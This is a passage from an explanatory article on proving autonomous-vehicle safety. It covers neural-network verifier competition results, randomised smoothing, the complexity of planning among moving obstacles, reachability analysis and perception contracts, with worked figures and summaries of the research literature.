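| Small camera movements indoors | 5,376 | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
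| Collins Aerospace | about 1.2 million | 3,600 s | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues verified the aircraft networks in 2017. Verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes.

The traffic-sign results are much worse. The three networks take images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and the problems allow each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 levels. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on the rest. One of the networks nevertheless labels 96 per cent of German test signs correctly. Most of the networks' weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory, which is unusual, so the results may not carry over to other networks.

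α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, so a high parameter count alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. But the problems ranged from changes to a single pixel up to changes to every pixel, and a small change leaves few units undecided. The Collins Aerospace network is the only one of the eight with an input close to the size of a camera image. The tools found counterexamples for that network but produced no proofs.

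A one-megapixel colour camera produces about three million values per image, roughly 370 times as many as the reduced YOLO detector takes in, and a driverless car has several cameras. Companies rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars, but Alpamayo 1, a driving model that Nvidia released openly in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, more than 70 times as many as VGG16. The comparison is inexact because Alpamayo 1 plans as well as perceives, but it gives some idea of the difference in size.

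Engineers can narrow the gap by training networks to be easy to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of these images correctly. Of two networks trained for changes of two grey levels, the more accurate labelled 85 per cent of test images correctly. The other had the higher certified accuracy, which is the share of images labelled correctly with a proof that no such change would alter the label. Its certified accuracy was 66 per cent. For changes of eight levels, accuracy fell below 58 per cent and certified accuracy to about 35 per cent. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

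A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. On a set of small image networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such checks matter more as the tools become harder to inspect. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant.

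### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, not its internal workings. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the label the network gives most often.

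Changing the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the votes can't change by much, whatever the network is like inside. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. The winner then stays the same for every change shorter than

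R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample, and there is a small chance that the estimates are wrong.

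Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. An image from a one-megapixel camera has three million values, and a change spread evenly over all of them has a length of √3,000,000, or about 1,732, times the change to each. The certificate therefore allows each value to change by only 0.00067, which is 0.17 of one grey level out of 255. It doesn't cover even one black pixel turning white, because that changes three colour values by 1 each and has a length of 1.73, and a sticker on a stop sign makes a far larger change.

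More noise gives a larger radius but also obscures the picture. To certify the same image against a change of two grey levels in every value, the radius R would have to be about 13.6. With the same vote shares, this would require noise with a standard deviation σ of 5.8, almost six times the full range from black to white.

Using another kind of noise does not solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that, to certify robustness to a fixed change in every pixel value, the noise added to almost every value must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of values. Their theorem applies to methods that work for every possible network using only its votes, so a method that exploits the structure of a particular network might do better.

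The limit is also less severe for large objects than the formula suggests. If a camera with four times as many pixels photographs the same lorry, the network can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. It can then tolerate twice as much noise, and the certificate per pixel value stays the same. But cars have high-resolution cameras partly to detect people at a distance, and the network has little to average when a person covers only a few hundred pixels.

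Another family of methods limits how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. If no score can change by more than L times the size of the change to the image, and the winning score leads by m, then no change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the label. The network has to be built so that L is small, but computing the certificate takes almost no extra time. LipNeXt, a 2026 design cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), extends these methods to models with about a billion parameters, so certificates are available for large networks as well as tiny ones. For these larger networks, the main weakness is usually that the certificate covers only very small changes to the image.

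### Detectors, lidar and moving cameras

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A car needs a detector, which also reports where each object is and may find dozens at once. *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets. Some researchers have proved a minimum overlap between a detector's box and the true one for every image in a perturbation set, but only for detectors that look for a single object.

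To make the reduced YOLO detector used in the competition, its developers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and shrank the image to 52 by 52 pixels. A proof must show that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, which α,β-CROWN did in 66 of 72 cases. This requirement does not cover false detections, so a detector would pass even if it also reported a lorry in the next lane that isn't there.

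Smoothing works for detectors too. *LipSSD* singles out a variant called median smoothing, which provides guarantees for both the labels and the box coordinates. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and reports the median of each coordinate. A change to the image whose length is at most σ can't move that median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy results. If that range runs from column 400 to column 430 for the left edge of a pedestrian's box, the reported edge is guaranteed to stay within those 30 columns, which may not be precise enough to tell whether the person is in the car's path.

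For lidar, the possible changes are different, because laser returns can move or vanish, and false ones can appear. In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021), Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues reported certifying 95.7 per cent of point clouds in one test against rotations of up to 60 degrees. That range is wide, but the network was classifying single objects, whereas a car has to pick objects out of a whole street. A rotation also adds no points, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who adds false ones.

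In the indoor camera-movement benchmark in the table, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems, but the images are only 32 by 56 pixels and the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 17 miles per hour covers a hundredth of a millimetre in just over a millionth of a second. Camera movement seems to suit verification better than pixel noise does, since a single number can describe it, but the benchmark gives the verifier a lowest and highest value for each pixel separately. Part of the difficulty is that the resulting set also contains many images that no camera movement could produce.

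A generator network can avoid this problem. Another benchmark in the competition joins two networks. The first draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. It only has to search over five numbers, although the largest combined network has 68 million parameters. The two best tools each proved this property in 8 of the 21 problems and disproved it in 12. Such a proof covers every image the generator can draw from those five numbers, but no others. If the generator never learned to draw spray from a lorry's wheels, for example, the proof doesn't apply to driving behind a lorry on a wet motorway.

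### The next image

Even a million certified photographs of pedestrians would not amount to a guarantee for driving, because the proofs would not cover the next pedestrian the car meets. Each certificate covers only one image's perturbation set. In a tenth of a second, a car at 17 miles per hour moves 76 centimetres, and edges, shadows and reflections shift in the picture. Many pixels change by more than a few grey levels, so the new image lies outside the set.

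The million certificates would provide some statistical evidence. If engineers had drawn the photographs at random from the conditions the car will face, and 90 per cent were certified, then about 90 per cent of future images should be certifiable too. But this is an estimate of average reliability, and it depends on future conditions matching the sampled ones, which no verifier can check. Images from the same drive are also far from independent, so a million frames may contain only a few thousand different situations.

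A car could try to certify each image as it arrives, but this can take too long. The competition allowed eight minutes for one small traffic sign, and Cohen's team used 100,000 noisy copies of each image they certified. At a hundredth of a second per copy, that would take almost 17 minutes, and the car would collect thousands more images in that time. Speed-limited networks are fast enough, but with any of these methods a stable answer can still be wrong. A network that confidently mistakes a crouching child for a bin could receive a certificate for that answer.

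### What the certificates are good for

Refuting a requirement is often more useful than proving it, because the verifier returns a counterexample, an image that engineers can inspect, add to the training data or use to compare two versions of the software. Ordinary testing can miss such images, whereas a verifier searches the set of allowed images systematically. One competition benchmark is designed to hide counterexamples from standard attack methods, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems, though the organisers penalised one of its answers.

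Certificates can also reveal differences that average accuracy hides. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports in its title that certified robustness varies greatly between models that differ only in their random starting point. If that holds for driving networks, a developer who retrains a detector can't assume the old certificates still apply, even if only the starting point has changed.

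Researchers are also trying to extend proofs from single images to ranges of driving conditions. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), for example, aims to prove how end-to-end steering behaves in conditions nobody has driven in. A proof that covers everything between two tested conditions would be more useful to a car developer than one that covers imperceptible changes to a photograph, though someone would still have to choose which conditions to vary.

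Proofs are strongest for networks with only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. The aircraft networks take five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Katz and colleagues could therefore prove properties over whole ranges of these numbers, covering future encounters as well as recorded ones. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Cars also contain some networks of this kind after the perception stage. In the competition's benchmark for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems, proving 34 and refuting 16. Such a network can take that distance as an input, but the perception system still has to measure it correctly.

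## Why is it hard to prove that a planned manoeuvre is safe?

Suppose perception works perfectly, so the car knows the exact position, speed and shape of everything in view. Developers would still have to prove that the planner's chosen path and speed stay safe whatever other road users do next. The computation needed for such a proof grows steeply with the number of vehicles. And if the proof must cover everything other vehicles are physically capable of doing, there may be no safe way forward.

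### Obstacles that follow a timetable

In the simplest version of the problem, the planner knows in advance how every other road user will move, and nothing the car does can change those movements. *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Reif and Sharir, 1994) studies this problem for a body that must reach a given place at a given time without entering any moving obstacle. The paper's list of applications includes a car that steers itself among other cars on a highway.

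A planner can treat time as an extra dimension. If time runs upwards, a parked car becomes a vertical pillar, a moving car becomes a slanted one, and a safe trip is a path that climbs between the pillars. A limit on speed means the path can't lean too far.

Reif and Sharir proved that the three-dimensional problem is PSPACE-hard if the obstacles can rotate, even for a single disc with a limited top speed. Their proof simulates a computer with moving obstacles. Rotating half-discs sweep the disc through a system of tubes, and the binary digits of the time when it returns to its starting point encode the computer's entire memory. "Test boxes" send the disc through different exits depending on those digits, and "delay boxes" then hold it just long enough for its next return time to encode the computer's next state. The disc reaches its goal on schedule only if the computer accepts its input,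 so planning the disc's motion is at least as hard as predicting the computer's answer.

Traffic contains nothing like these delay boxes, which need obstacles whose speeds grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Reif and Sharir left open whether the problem stays PSPACE-hard at moderate speeds. They remark that the construction also works in a plane, with a single moving point as the only obstacle, if the point's path is irregular enough. Canny and Reif (1987), in *New Lower Bound Techniques for Robot Motion Planning Problems*, studied a case closer to driving and showed that planning in the plane with a speed limit is NP-hard. LaValle (2020), in a robotics textbook, describes the speed-limited problem as PSPACE-hard even when the obstacles move in straight-line pieces. All these results model a body with a top speed in moving traffic. They leave out steering, limits on acceleration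 and, most importantly, uncertainty about what the traffic will do.

Some cases are easy. If the body can move only along a line while polygons pass across it, Reif and Sharir's algorithm can find a safe motion in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of edges on the obstacles. A car that stays in its lane and chooses only its speed while others cross ahead is roughly in this position. Planning in two dimensions is also fast for a fixed number of obstacles that move at constant velocity without rotating. An ordinary junction would therefore be manageable if everyone's movements were known in advance.

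### Drivers who react

Real drivers respond to what the car does, and a worst-case proof has to assume that their responses are hostile. Reif and Tate (1993), in *Continuous Alternation*, modelled this as a pursuit game. An evader tries to reach a goal among fixed obstacles while a pursuer tries to stop it, and each always knows the other's exact position. They proved that deciding whether the evader has a winning strategy in three dimensions takes exponential time in the worst case, even though only two objects move. Unlike the NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproven assumption about computation.

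The game models an opponent who reacts, but it assumes both players have perfect information and can change speed instantly. The proof also requires extreme precision, because it encodes a computer's memory in the evader's exact position across the width of a tunnel, which makes the evader exponentially small.

Finding a winning strategy is much easier if there is one that always keeps the evader at least ε from the pursuer and the obstacles. Reif and Tate's algorithm can then find a winning strategy in time (n/ε)^O(1), where n is the number of bits needed to describe the obstacles, though in some versions the evader must slightly exceed its speed limit. *Complexity of Planning* (2020) similarly suggests that exact planners generally need so much computation because they must solve every solvable case, including those in which the robot has to pass arbitrarily close to an obstacle.

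These theorems rule out a planner that is fast, exact and able to handle every arrangement of obstacles. They don't show that safe driving is impossible to plan, since a car shouldn't try to squeeze through a one-millimetre gap. Reif and Tate's approximation also handles only two players, and each further vehicle would add its own position and speed to the search.

### Hidden intentions and changes of mode

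Even a car that perfectly perceives everything in view can locate a cyclist but can't observe where she wants to go, and it can't detect a child completely hidden by a van. Researchers model such situations as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the true state changes with known probabilities and the planner has to act on incomplete information about it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a limited number of steps is tractable when the planner can see the whole state, but PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden. With a partly hidden state, the planner must prepare a response to every sequence of observations. If each step has ten possible observations, there are ten billion sequences after ten steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning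 and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999) that, without a limit on the number of steps, no program can always decide whether some plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability.

Both results model hidden intentions and hidden people, but their states are abstract and leave out the roads and physics that might make the problem easier. They also assume the probabilities are known, which makes the problem easier than real driving, where nobody knows the probability that a particular cyclist will turn left. The undecidability result matters less for driving, because a car can plan several seconds ahead and then plan again.

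Uncertainty about the robot's own movement can make planning even harder. Reif and Tate report an earlier proof by Canny and Reif about a robot that feels its way along surfaces with imprecise control. Planning for it in three dimensions is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer could check, though not necessarily find, in exponential time. The theorem concerns sliding contact with obstacles, which a car should avoid altogether, and the closest thing in driving is probably a skid on ice.

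A driving program also switches between modes, such as following, braking and changing lanes, while position and speed vary continuously within each mode. Engineers call this a hybrid system. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), asked when a program can decide whether such a system will ever reach a bad state. A program can do so if each variable changes at a rate within fixed limits and the system resets the variable whenever those limits change. Without the reset, even one such variable can make the question undecidable. A car's position doesn't jump to a new value when the car begins to brake, so a driving model generally falls outside the decidable class. But the theorem allows unlimited time and relies on exact values, which any real disturbance would make inexact. In many simple models, it doesn't rule out a proof about the next few seconds.

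### Reachability as a game

Most attempts to guarantee safe motion use reachability analysis, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022). This analysis computes a vehicle's reachable set, which is every state the vehicle could be in after a given time. The worst-case version models driving as a game against an opponent who controls all the other vehicles and tries to cause a crash.

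A computer can solve the game on a grid. It picks a set of points along the range of each variable, such as speed, and treats each combination of values as one cell. It marks every cell in which two vehicles overlap. It then marks every cell where, whatever the car does in the next tenth of a second, the opponent can respond in a way that leads to a marked cell. The computer repeats this step until it has looked far enough ahead. The car can avoid a collision from any cell that is still unmarked, and the calculation also shows which action to take there.

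In symbols, let d(x) be the distance between the vehicles in state x, negative if they overlap. Let u be the car's action, w the opponent's reply, and f(x, u, w) the state that follows. Starting from V₀ = d, each step computes

V_{k+1}(x) = min( d(x), max_u min_w V_k(f(x, u, w)) )

If V_k(x) is above zero, the car can avoid contact for k steps against any opponent. As the steps get ever shorter, the equation for V_k becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Computers usually solve that equation on a grid too, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020) explain in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*.

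A simple model of a car has four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. At 100 grid points per variable, one car needs 100⁴, or 10⁸, cells. At four bytes each, they take up 400 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Two cars need 10¹⁶ cells, or 40 petabytes, and four cars need 10³². A computer that updated a billion billion cells per second would take about three million years to go through those once. Over 100 metres of road, this grid has only roughly one point per metre, which is too coarse to tell a scrape from a near miss. Chiu and colleagues add acceleration and the angle of the front wheels, making six variables per car, so two of their cars would need 10²⁴ cells on the same grid.

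Engineers can reduce this work in two ways, but both have limits. For two cars on an open surface, only their relative position, relative heading and two speeds matter, which leaves five variables and 10¹⁰ cells. But kerbs and lane markings make the absolute positions matter again. Engineers can also analyse the other vehicles one at a time, but this can miss cases where the only way to avoid one vehicle is to move left and a second vehicle is already there.

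The remaining option is to simplify the model, but then the proof may apply to a car that doesn't behave much like the real one. Zhao and colleagues compare formal methods, simulation and road tests on several criteria. They rate formal methods lowest for the realism of their models and attribute this to poor scalability.

### Cheaper calculations and looser bounds

A program can avoid the grid by tracking only an interval for each variable, much as the fastest network verifiers do. These intervals are also loose, so they include values the variable can't reach. Because the program calculates each moment's intervals from the previous ones, the excess can grow as the vehicle moves.

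*Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020) gives an example with one variable. A quantity x shrinks towards zero at an uncertain rate of between x and 2x per second, while a disturbance pushes it by at most 0.05 per second. The true value settles within about 0.05 of zero. But a simple interval method, which tracks the range of possible values of x, calculates how each end of the range moves from the worst value at the other end. Once the range contains zero, its width w therefore grows at a rate of 2w + 0.1 per second, and a range one unit wide becomes more than 400 units wide within three seconds. Such a method might soon predict that a car drifting back to the centre of its lane could be anywhere on the road.

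Their own method avoids this growth in many systems by tracking how the uncertain parts of the model depend on one another. It also narrows the uncertainty as data come in. A plan that avoids every collision within the predicted intervals will also avoid them in reality, with a stated probability. The guarantee assumes that the vehicles follow linear equations of a known form, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that the measurement noise meets certain conditions.

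Verifiers can sometimes handle a very large number of variables. Bak, Tran and Johnson's *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2019) handled systems far larger than any traffic scene, but those systems follow fixed linear equations and have no opponent choosing the worst reply at each moment. The problems solved for the full game are much smaller. Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that learns to satisfy the game's equation. They tested it on a nine-variable collision problem and a ten-variable problem with two vehicles in a narrow passage. For the second, a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ cells. Ten variables are enough to describe two cars, or three in a very simple model, but not a busy junction. The network's solution is approximate, so it needs a separate check before it can support a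 guarantee.

Loose bounds can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. Since 2021, German law has required automated vehicles to have an accident prevention system that is designed to avoid damage and, where some harm is unavoidable, prioritises human life. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a car has to work out whether a collision is still avoidable. If the car overestimates what the other driver can do, it may start preparing for an impact when it could still swerve.

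### When every way forward looks unsafe

The other difficulty is that even an exact reachable set can be too large to drive around, which more computing power wouldn't fix. Suppose another vehicle can change its velocity by up to 7 metres per second every second, in any direction. After t seconds, it could be anywhere within ½ × 7 × t² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. That is 3.5 metres after one second, about the width of a lane, 14 metres after two seconds and more than 31 after three. This exaggerates what a car can do, since cars can't slide sideways at will or accelerate as hard as they brake, but not by enough to matter. On a typical two-lane road, an oncoming driver has to drift only about 1.5 metres to hit a car in the next lane. Under these assumptions that takes roughly two-thirds of a second, so nobody could ever prove it safe to drive past oncoming traffic.

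Other drivers can hit a car even when it has stopped, so almost no car on a public road can guarantee that it will avoid a collision whatever anyone else does. Designers have to weaken that requirement. Some of the planners that Chiu and colleagues review guarantee only that the car won't be at fault in a collision, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that others behave within reasonable limits. Other planners in their review do avoid everywhere that another vehicle could physically go, but their manoeuvres are excessively cautious.

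Trautman and Krause gave this overcaution its usual name, the "freezing robot problem", in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a study of robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, a planner that models people as moving obstacles classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours where a person would walk through.

Trautman and Krause argued that robots fail to find a safe path through a crowd because they don't account for how people make room for one another. Suppose a row of people is walking towards a robot that is 60 centimetres wide, with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. If the robot treats their paths as fixed, it will find no way through, however accurately it predicts them. Earlier researchers had tried to make uncertain predictions more precise, which would not solve this problem.

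Their planner therefore predicts everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. It samples many combinations of paths and gives little weight to any in which two paths come too close. The robot then follows its own path from the most likely combination. When the team tested the planner on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, its paths were about as good as the ones the pedestrians took, or better. In another test, a planner that only reduced the uncertainty in its predictions was still much too cautious, but the joint planner wasn't.

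The people in a recording can't respond to a robot, so the experiment shows only that the planned paths resembled good human ones. It doesn't test whether a crowd would make room for a robot. The method also can't guarantee safety in the worst case, because it relies on people probably stepping aside. A mistake at walking pace in a crowd may cause only a bump, but a driver who doesn't make room for a merging car can cause a serious crash.

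### What planners assume about other drivers

Most driving systems finish predicting what other drivers will do before they start planning, which makes them overcautious and poor at negotiating, according to Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019) in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*. Their planner instead predicts how other drivers will respond to each action it could take. Because the drivers' exact behaviour is uncertain, it tests each plan against a set of driver models and picks the one with the best worst-case result.

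The robust planner was tested in simulation on a car approaching a busy roundabout. The score rewards driving fast along the route and avoiding collisions. In one experiment, the planner had information about how the other drivers behaved but not which exits they would take. Over 100 runs, a planner that picked one possibility at random and treated it as certain had a worst score of 2.09. The robust planner's worst score was 8.99, close to the 9.83 of a planner given the correct exits. Its average was also higher than the random-choice planner's, at 10.78 against 8.85, so planning for the worst case didn't lower the average score. When the exits were known but driving styles varied, robust planning raised the worst score from 1.99 to 7.88.

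These results depend on the set of driver models that the planner assumes. The simulated drivers all came from that set, and all of them adjusted their speed to keep a safe gap. The planner could pull out expecting others to slow down, and in the simulation they did. The set doesn't include a drunk driver or one who reverses to reach a missed exit, so the planner's worst case doesn't cover them.

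Chiu and colleagues allow for dangerous drivers, but only for a limited time. Their car plans 15 seconds ahead as if everyone else will try to get close to it for the next few moments and then go back to driving cooperatively. An oncoming car, for example, might swerve into its lane and then return. The car soon plans again, much as a defensive driver allows for somebody who is briefly distracted. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of vehicles, so twice as many vehicles take about eight times as long. The method is still fast enough to run in real time in their simulations.

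It is hard to choose how long the imagined danger should last. If it lasts for the whole 15 seconds, the car becomes overcautious again, but if it lasts for only two, the plan doesn't account for a driver who looks at a phone for three. The paper suggests choosing the longest period that keeps changes to the car's normal path acceptably small, so the amount of danger the car allows for depends partly on how much change is acceptable. The method also finds only an approximate, local solution to the game, so it makes the car more defensive without proving that it is safe.

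A stronger proof is possible if every vehicle follows the same rules. In *Rules of the Road* (2020), Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues design a protocol in which each car always keeps enough distance to brake to a stop. Cars ahead have precedence over cars behind. When two cars want the same space for a lane change, they exchange messages and compare tokens to decide which may go. The team proved that cars following the protocol never collide, however heavy the traffic.

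The proof assumes a simplified road made of grid points and a single type of car. Each car must also know the positions and intentions of nearby cars and be able to query their tokens, but human drivers and cyclists can't answer such queries. Even if every car met these conditions, the proof that they all eventually reach their destinations covers only sparse traffic. In a traffic jam the cars would still not collide, but some might never arrive.

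## Do guarantees for the parts add up to a guarantee for the car?

Proofs about perception cover single images and leave out what the car does next, while proofs about planning usually assume perfect information about the car's surroundings. Engineers can sometimes combine the two, but they need a limit on perception errors, a planner that keeps the car safe when errors stay within that limit, and evidence that they do so on the road.

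### How one proof can rest on another

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can avoid speeding by keeping its reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit. The driver needs to know the speedometer's maximum error but not how it works.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that the planner and controls keep the car safe as long as perception's error stays within some bound ε, and they show separately that it does. In the earlier braking example, a car at 17 miles per hour needed 6.4 metres to stop. If perception can overstate the distance to a child by up to half a metre, the car must start braking while the reported distance is still at least 6.9 metres. That calculation is simple, but it is much harder to show that a neural network never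 overstates the distance to any child on any street by more than half a metre.

Engineers can at least test that claim without defining a child in terms of pixels. They compare the reported distance with the true one, which they can measure on a test track or read from a simulator.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues have turned this idea into perception contracts. For each true state x of a vehicle, such as its position in the lane, a contract M gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Conformance means the perception system's estimate always falls inside M(x) in every environment the contract covers. Correctness means the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) it acts on. If both hold, the vehicle is safe in those environments. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness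 harder to prove.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) applied the method to lane keeping in a simulated electric vehicle. A network called LaneNet estimated the car's distance from the centre of its lane and its heading, and a standard controller steered accordingly. The car started up to 1.2 metres from the middle of the lane and up to 15 degrees off course, and its centre had to stay within 2 metres of the middle. The team divided these starting positions into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they calculated how large an error in LaneNet's estimates the controller could tolerate without letting the car's deviation grow. They then ran LaneNet on simulated images of straight roads, by day and at dawn. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90 per cent of its estimates stayed within that limit.

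The contract failed in other cells, including those around the centre of the lane. When a car is perfectly placed, any misreading makes it deviate slightly, so a proof that the deviation never grows cannot allow any misreading. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the car is already where it should be. That seems right for small wobbles, but it leaves the proof without a usable bound in the position where a car spends most of its time. They also warn that the percentages are not the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions uniformly and a car in real driving is in some positions more often than others.

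In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the method to land a simulated aircraft by camera, running the actual perception code. The landing approach begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position. The team varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm estimates the perception errors across the whole range of lighting and computes where they could take the aircraft. If the aircraft might leave the boxes, the algorithm drops the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors and repeats the analysis.

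After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a range of lighting conditions in which the aircraft provably stays inside the boxes, as long as perception conforms to the contract. Surprisingly, it excluded certain sun angles at near-normal brightness because glare made the network lose the runway's key points, though the same angles were fine in dimmer light. Eight of ten simulated landings in the excluded conditions broke the requirement, while all 30 in the permitted conditions met it.

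But the theorem requires every estimate to conform, and only 92.4 per cent did in the samples used to build the contract. During the 30 landings the figure was 98.6 per cent, and one aircraft left the region computed for it in the proof, though it stayed inside the boxes. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in ten. The team used 40,000 samples to estimate conformance to within one percentage point, with 99.9 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one estimate in a million breaks the contract, they would need about seven million independent samples, all of them conforming. Mitra fairly described what his team can offer, in Quanta Magazine, as "a statistical guarantee" of how far a network meets its bounds.

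Contracts can also be useful while a car is driving. The car can't look up M(x), because it doesn't know its true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore work backwards from an estimate to all the states that could have produced it, and make the car act on the riskiest. If the camera reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead, but in fog a vehicle only 20 metres away could produce the same reading, the car brakes as if the gap were 20 metres. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had broken its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected trips by only 2.8 per cent on average. They suggest the other 12 failed because the contract, which a second network had learned from data, did not fully conform.

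A contract built in one city may not hold in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that weakens as the surroundings become less familiar. The method uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that perception errors there fall within the range already modelled. If the errors do fall within that range, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 1 − β. With γ at 10 per cent and β at 1 per cent, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, because the guarantee covers nothing outside the modelled range. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones, but the team tested it only on an artificial waypoint-following task and on a toy car that rocks its way up a hill.

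### Proofs that include the camera

With a contract, developers treat perception as a black box and measure its errors. They can instead include a model of the camera in the proof, using a generator network like the one in the competition benchmark for estimating distance. That benchmark covered one estimate at a time, but a generator can also stand in for the camera as the vehicle moves. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz, who led the Reluplex work), Corso and colleagues did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. They trained a generator on 10,000 flight simulator images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. It produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line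 is in view.

The team connected the generator's output to the steering network's input, making one network with four inputs instead of 128. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the sharpest left and right turns the network could output in each cell. From these they worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10 degrees of the right heading, gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

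As in that benchmark, the proof covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of the generator's inputs because extreme values produced unrealistic images. They also searched for the closest generated image to each training image, and even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator learned its training data, but all of that data came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. They left other weather and times of day to later work. This is a serious omission, because Fremont and colleagues report that another aircraft-taxiing network performed poorly in tests at certain times of day.

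Later work has improved the calculations. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) joins several rounds of seeing and steering into one larger network, so less error builds up between rounds. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that must use camera images to brake in an emergency. Their generator's extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can tell which conditions a proof covers.

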